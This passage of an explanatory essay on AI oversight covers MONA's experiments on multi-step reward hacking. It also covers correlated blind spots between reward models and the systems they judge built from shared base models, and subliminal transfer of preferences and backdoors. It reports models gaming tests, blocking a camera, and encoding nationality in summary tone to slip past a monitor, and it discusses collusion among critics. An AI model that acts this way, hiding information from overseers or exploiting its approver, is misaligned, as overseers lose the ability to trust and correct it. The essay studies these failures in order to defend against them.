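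These results average only two training runs per method, and the approver was a network trained on the true rewards. Each approval agent trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge. Human approvers would also have to rate actions the agent did not take, without seeing what would have followed.

### Paying for foresight instead of results

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), keeps decoupled approval's one-step training but drops the decoupling. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system needs at least two steps to get a high score for something its designers don't want. MONA doesn't try to keep the system ignorant. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, had argued that a useful system must know a great deal about people.

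Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus everything the system expects to earn later. MONA replaces the later earnings with an overseer's forecast:

ordinary: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A(s, a) is the overseer's judgment of how much action *a*, taken in situation *s*, helps with the rest of the task. The overseer may think hard, ask the system for an explanation or commission research, but must not look at the action's actual outcome.

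This differs from simply shortening the time horizon. Suppose a programming system writes tests for its own code, then writes the code, and the tests earn nothing by themselves. With invented figures:

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Later score for passing them | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training counts, with approval added | 1.2 | 1.5 |
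| What a short horizon alone counts | 0 | 0 |
| What MONA counts | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A short horizon alone gives the system no reason to prefer thorough or easy tests. MONA favours thorough tests as long as the overseer slightly prefers them, even if the overseer doesn't realize that easy tests are the start of a cheat.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues' first environment implemented this programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash. An AI rater scored the tests for correctness and validity but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was asked to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, always with a list already in order, and code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality held-out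 tests.

In the loan environment, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way came close to a perfect score and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh.

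The researchers once accidentally ran this experiment with the monitor's sign reversed, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hid nationality. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training began. So keeping a monitor's verdict out of the reward, as developers of reasoning models try to do, probably would not have prevented the hidden code.

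The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera's view with one box can push in both and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a preprint, takes exact figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the job properly in 7.7%. After MONA training, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and the agent stopped cheating.

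Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions. The bidders tried to collude, sometimes by signalling their limits in opening bids, but they settled into normal bidding, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Why the approver has to prefer the honest plan

In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's lead researchers, Filan (2025) asked why the programming model didn't write easy tests anyway. If the rater judges only correctness, an easy test scores as well as a thorough one and is shorter. Lindner thought it was mainly because the rater also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although it wasn't instructed to. He and his colleagues had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He considered the rater a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't evaluate tests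 perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd.

That is plausible, but it makes the result depend on the approver. MONA removes the reward for setting up a cheat, but something else has to steer the system away from it. If an approval predictor scored the two kinds of test equally, the outcome would depend on what the model tends to write by default.

The approver can also bring outcomes back into training. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the loan task's rater with a frozen copy of the model that read each summary and made a decision, and they used the result as the approval. The system being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model detected it. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing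 why.

An approval predictor fits MONA's rule if developers train it on people's opinions of plans, collected before anyone carried them out. A predictor trained on satisfaction surveys taken afterwards learns whatever made past outcomes look good, including successful deception, and may reward the first step toward it. More accurate forecasts of eventual approval could then make MONA less safe.

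Developers can also let outcomes back into training through selection, by training several systems with MONA and building the next generation on whichever one gets the best results in use.

### Learned approvers and lost performance

The grid world's approver was ideal, because the researchers calculated its forecasts from a policy that did the task properly. Heath replaced it with a learned approver made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

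This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The approver also had a classifier for cheating, which MONA is supposed to manage without. A longer run could end in competent work or in renewed cheating. It would be inexpensive and more useful than another test with an ideal approver.

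MONA loses some performance by design, because it rules out good plans that people can't understand as well as bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by how promising they looked would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and patch those systems' cheating.

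A policy trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. This is because the policy always takes the best action by the expert's own estimates, which the expert may not do.

### What a single step can still do

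Neither design stops the system from finding a single output that the approver wrongly approves. In the programming task, some models wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Because Farquhar and colleagues knew what this cheat looked like, they were able to discourage it with a penalty of 0.002 per character. Hard-coding answers to ten tests at 40 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8, while passing every test added 1.

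A chatbot's answer to one question is a single step, so MONA is the same there as ordinary training on the approver's score and would not have changed Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves. Decoupled approval wouldn't have helped either, because the policies in that study never tampered with the reward model.

Smaller steps leave less room for this. *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, argues that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and that an exploit confined to one action is more likely to be useless than dangerous. A commenter objected that a system trained for long enough on a judge's opinion of each action would learn to impress the judge and get nothing done. A reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would see the mistake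 at the next step and approve going back. The reply was about fairly weak systems and an overseer who notices mistakes. A frozen approval predictor may make the same mistake every time, and training will teach the system to exploit it.

Filan also raised the researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that an overseer who approves an action because of its expected results can be wrong about those results. In Ngo's example, an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the opening paragraph and imagines a bestseller, but the finished book would be propaganda for AI. Although the system gets no reward from the later chapters, its training has still rewarded the first step of a long plan that the overseer would have rejected.

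## Screeners and screened systems built from the same base model

Developers usually make an approval predictor by fine-tuning a base model on people's choices, and the screened system often comes from the same base model or a similar one. This undermines the last of the four measures, building the two separately, because the screened system starts with much of the predictor's information about people and both tend to miss the same faults. Training one on the other's outputs can also give it traits that nobody can see in those outputs.

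### What a predictor inherits from its base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every entry in its vocabulary as a reply. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based reward model had given its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one had scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

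Across 54 versions of the prompt, Llama reward models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma reward models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which still did not close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Qwen. Another group's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons,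 though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities. Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, so it reveals little about how a predictor would judge a hospital timetable. But it does show that a predictor's preferences come partly from its base model, as well as from the people whose choices it learned.

If a policy and its reward model share a base model, their biases compound. For example, if the base model is twice as likely to write "freedom" as "love", and the reward model's preference for "freedom" is strong enough to double those odds, the trained policy will favour "freedom" four to one. A reward model from another family that preferred "love" by the same margin would instead make the odds even, which would be right only if people were evenly divided between the two words.

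A generator from the same family doesn't have to learn this part of what the predictor tends to approve from verdicts. Drexler thought that broad knowledge was harmless in itself, even in a system that engineers urban transport, because training can keep a system focused on a narrow task. His example was machine translation, where knowing more about the world improves translations. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit designer is a harder case. If its training rewards designs that examiners accept, knowledge of the examiners helps it do the task it was trained on, so keeping it focused on that task offers no protection.

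### Faults that both models miss

A generator that recognizes a fault in its own draft will usually fix it, so it acts as a first checker. Suppose it misses 10% of faults, and the predictor also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

Faults get past both 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5 and 10% of the time when it is 1, at which point the predictor adds nothing.

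Adding more checkers built from the same base model may not help much. Suppose each checker misses 10% of all faults. Half of those, or 5% of all faults, are ones that no model built from that base can detect, and the checkers' other misses are independent. Two checkers together then miss 5.3% of faults, and ten still miss about 5%. If all their misses were independent, ten checkers would together miss one fault in ten billion.

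Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of overlap in real language models. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA uses the probabilities the models give each option, so two models that make different mistakes count as disagreeing. For two equally accurate checkers that give plain yes/no verdicts, κ equals ρ. In the example, independent checkers would agree on 82% of cases. At a correlation of 0.5 they agree on 91%, so κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

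Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark open-ended answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of those higher marks were deserved, since more accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

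Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They calculated this for every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
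| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by sharing a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by sharing an architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |

The random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and unrelated models can choose the same one. But a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark that mistake as correct, whatever the reason they share it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often most when the judge and the model came from the same company. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

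### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to those preferences. They called this *subliminal learning*. Their main experiments used an OpenAI fine-tuning service that has since closed. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of the work on models that anyone can download.

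The experiment begins with a "teacher", a model instructed to love a particular animal. The researchers show it short lists of numbers and ask it to continue each one with up to ten more, from 0 to 999. Software discards any reply containing anything but correctly formatted numbers. The researchers keep 10,000 of the 30,000 replies and use them to fine-tune a "student" that starts as the same model as the teacher. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the animal instruction. The researchers then ask both students about their favourite animal, without mentioning the teacher's.

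The student picked up the teacher's preference in tests with several animals, and the effect was even stronger with politicians. In one test with Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers did.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also found limits. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. The effect was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral. Nobody yet knows why Ministral is so little affected.

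Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the preference. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher that preferred pandas from the control's, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If that slight edge is real and the classifier's scores follow bell curves, each sequence provides about 0.008 bits of evidence about the teacher's preference, which adds up to about 80 bits over 10,000 sequences.

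Students can acquire skills and hidden behaviours this way, as well as favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model learned to count letters from unrelated data, reaching 59.8% accuracy, compared with 27.3% for the untrained model. It also reports that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, can transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss them.

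With an approval predictor, the danger depends on which system trains on the other's outputs. A predictor that only reads candidates and returns verdicts can't absorb anything from them, because its weights don't change. But if developers retrain the predictor on the screened system's latest outputs to counter overoptimization, that system's traits could pass to the predictor. The predictor's traits could also pass to the screened system if that system trains on explanations or model answers the predictor wrote.

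### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the data can be unrelated to the trait. It covers one small training step by a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher. The proof is short because it uses a linear approximation, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) use the same kind.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. The training that gives the teacher its trait moves its weights by a small amount Δ. For some input, such as a list of numbers, let the matrix J contain the derivative of each output with respect to each weight at θ₀. The teacher's output on that input differs from the student's by about JΔ.

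The student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference. With step size η, its weights move by

η Jᵀ J Δ

Does this take the student in the teacher's direction? Multiplying the student's movement by the teacher's gives

Δᵀ (η Jᵀ J Δ) = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the trait has changed the output. If Δ came from a gradient step that trained the trait, the student's step also improves its performance on the trait. The argument holds even when the input is unrelated to owls.

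For example, suppose a model has two weights, its liking for owls is 3w₁ + w₂, and the numbers it writes depend on w₁ + 2w₂. Training the teacher to like owls raises w₁ by 0.3 and w₂ by 0.1, so its liking for owls rises by 1.0 and its number output by 0.5. A student copying that change of 0.5, with a step size of 0.1, raises w₁ by 0.05 and w₂ by 0.1. Its liking for owls rises by 0.25, although it has only seen numbers. In a student whose liking for owls is instead 3w₁ − 2w₂, the same step would lower it by 0.05.

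The theorem doesn't cover a long training run, in which the student moves away from its starting point and the slopes change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested such a run on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three more with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, it could then read an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

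The student's training steps pointed only very slightly toward digit reading. Their average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed toward digit reading, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the three outputs as well as before. A developer can do this only for a known trait. A gentler method, which discouraged the student from drifting away from the original model early in training, left accuracy at 49%.

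### How well traits cross between different models

According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences carry traits mostly between models that share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this. It reports training a Qwen model on numbers from an OLMo teacher and an OLMo model on numbers from a Qwen teacher, with three animals in each direction. The students' preference for the teacher's animal stayed close to its original rate or fell.

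Later experiments produced weak exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports training a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward.

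In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) investigated what a teacher and student model must share for subliminal learning to occur. They used sets of small models whose developers had deliberately varied the random starting weights or the order of the training data. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they tried many training settings and counted the students that became more likely to name the target animal than every control student.

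| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

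No single factor was necessary for transfer. Even the pairs in the last row did better than chance, though transfer was much weaker between models with separate origins. Most of the models in the table had only 160 million parameters. In a second family of models, sharing the training text mattered at least as much as sharing the starting weights.

Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next word or word fragment. This is closer to a predictor scoring a screened system's work, although the probabilities reveal far more than one approval score per answer would. This version transferred preferences more consistently and with less training than the lists of numbers did. Removing the animals' names from the teacher's probabilities sharply reduced the effect, but some of it remained between copies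 of the same model.

Experiments with number data may also make separate base models look safer than they are. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which ordinary text carried traits from one model family to another, and predictors and screened systems mostly exchange ordinary text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a more reassuring result about long lines of descent, from an earlier experiment in which seven traits generally faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training.

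### Limits that start from the wrong number

The guarantees for query budgets and selection caps depend on how likely a screened system is to produce a bad but convincing candidate before it gets any feedback. Sharing a base model with the screener can make this much more likely.

Suppose every draft design starts with one fault, which the generator fixes if it detects it. The table shows how often both the generator and the predictor miss the fault.

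| | Each misses 1 fault in 10 | Each misses 1 fault in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Bits lost to the correlation | 2.5 | 9 |

The loss is greater for better checkers, because their low miss rates multiply to a tiny number only if the misses are independent. In the right-hand column, at a correlation of 0.5, the counting bound guarantees nothing after 11 yes/no verdicts instead of 20. This correlation also lowers any cap on selection by the same nine bits.

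These figures apply to a generator that makes honest mistakes. A generator that searches for designs its own model predicts people will accept could produce convincing bad designs much more often, as the second generator did in the transit example.

Withholding the predictor's gradient is also less effective when the base model is available. A developer could fine-tune the base model on public comparisons to make a stand-in predictor, then follow the stand-in's gradient. The stand-in would probably inherit many of the same preferences. That may be partly why training on PickScore's gradient in Clark and colleagues' experiment also raised scores on HPSv2, which shares PickScore's base model. One-way information flow can't prevent this, because what the predictor and the system it screens have in common comes from the base model, before the predictor scores any candidates.

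### Drexler's case for many different critics

Drexler expected developers to use highly capable AI systems to check each other, and he wanted to answer the objection that the systems would collude. He listed five conditions that make collusion harder:

- There are many systems, so a conspiracy has to include many of them.
- The conspiracy fails unless every system joins in.
- The systems differ, for example in their histories, or have opposing objectives.
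- Each makes one-off decisions and can't observe most of what the others do.
- They lack common knowledge of many circumstances that would matter to a conspiracy.

He thought developers would want most of this anyway. Answers tend to be better when several systems compete to propose them, and a varied set of critics catches more mistakes. Developers can also use fixed copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next. He concluded that collusion would be fragile and easy to prevent.

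A predictor with frozen weights that judges each candidate separately meets some of these conditions, but sharing a base model makes the third harder to meet. Drexler considered a worst case in which superintelligent systems deduce that others like themselves exist and cooperate without communicating. He answered that they would also deduce that systems unlike themselves exist, some in opposing roles, and see that collusion was risky. That answer is less convincing when a company builds all its proposers and critics from one base model, because the other systems really would be much like themselves.

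Critics can share blind spots without colluding. An honest critic that can't see a fault won't report it, however strong its incentive to do so. Adding critics helps against a conspiracy, because one defector can expose it, but the ten checkers in the earlier example still missed 5% of faults. Letting any critic veto a design also means rejecting more good designs. If ten critics each wrongly reject 5% of good designs, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 40% of them.

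### How much different origins help

Kim and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how much a developer gains by choosing a predictor built elsewhere. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with the same developer and architecture would choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time, compared with about 40% for models that differ in both. Random choice would give 13%, so changing both developer and architecture removes roughly a third of the agreement above chance. On Helm, changing the developer removes less than a tenth.

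On Helm, agreement on wrong answers rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, about six times the effect of sharing a developer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. When they compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that even switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not make the mistakes varied enough. Developers will want capable models as predictors, and on this evidence those are the models most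 likely to share the screened system's mistakes.

Choosing a less capable predictor because it makes different mistakes can easily backfire. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which companies used language models to rank real résumés. Companies hired the best applicants when each used one of the newest models from five developers. When each used a model picked at random from 20, their choices were less correlated but less accurate, and they hired worse applicants.

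The two-checker example shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Compare a predictor from the generator's family, which misses 10% of faults and has a correlation of 0.5 with the generator, with an outside predictor that misses 40% but has a correlation of only 0.1:

| Faults that the predictor passes | Same family | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the generator overlooked | 55% | 55% |
| Faults the generator could recognize | 5% | 38% |

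The outside predictor misses four times as many faults overall, yet it does just as well on the ones the generator overlooked. An outside predictor that missed 20% would do better on them, passing 32%. But the second row matters if the generator leaves in faults it recognizes, as it might if its training rewarded approval. A strong predictor from the same family is much better at catching those. A developer worried about both kinds of fault would need an outside predictor as well as one from the same family.

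A model can also be a better teacher when it differs from its student. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the students improved more when their mistakes were less similar to their teachers'. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher.

A developer can measure how independent two models are. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. When two checkers each miss 10% of 1,000 planted faults, about 10 faults should get past both if their misses are independent, and about 55 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.
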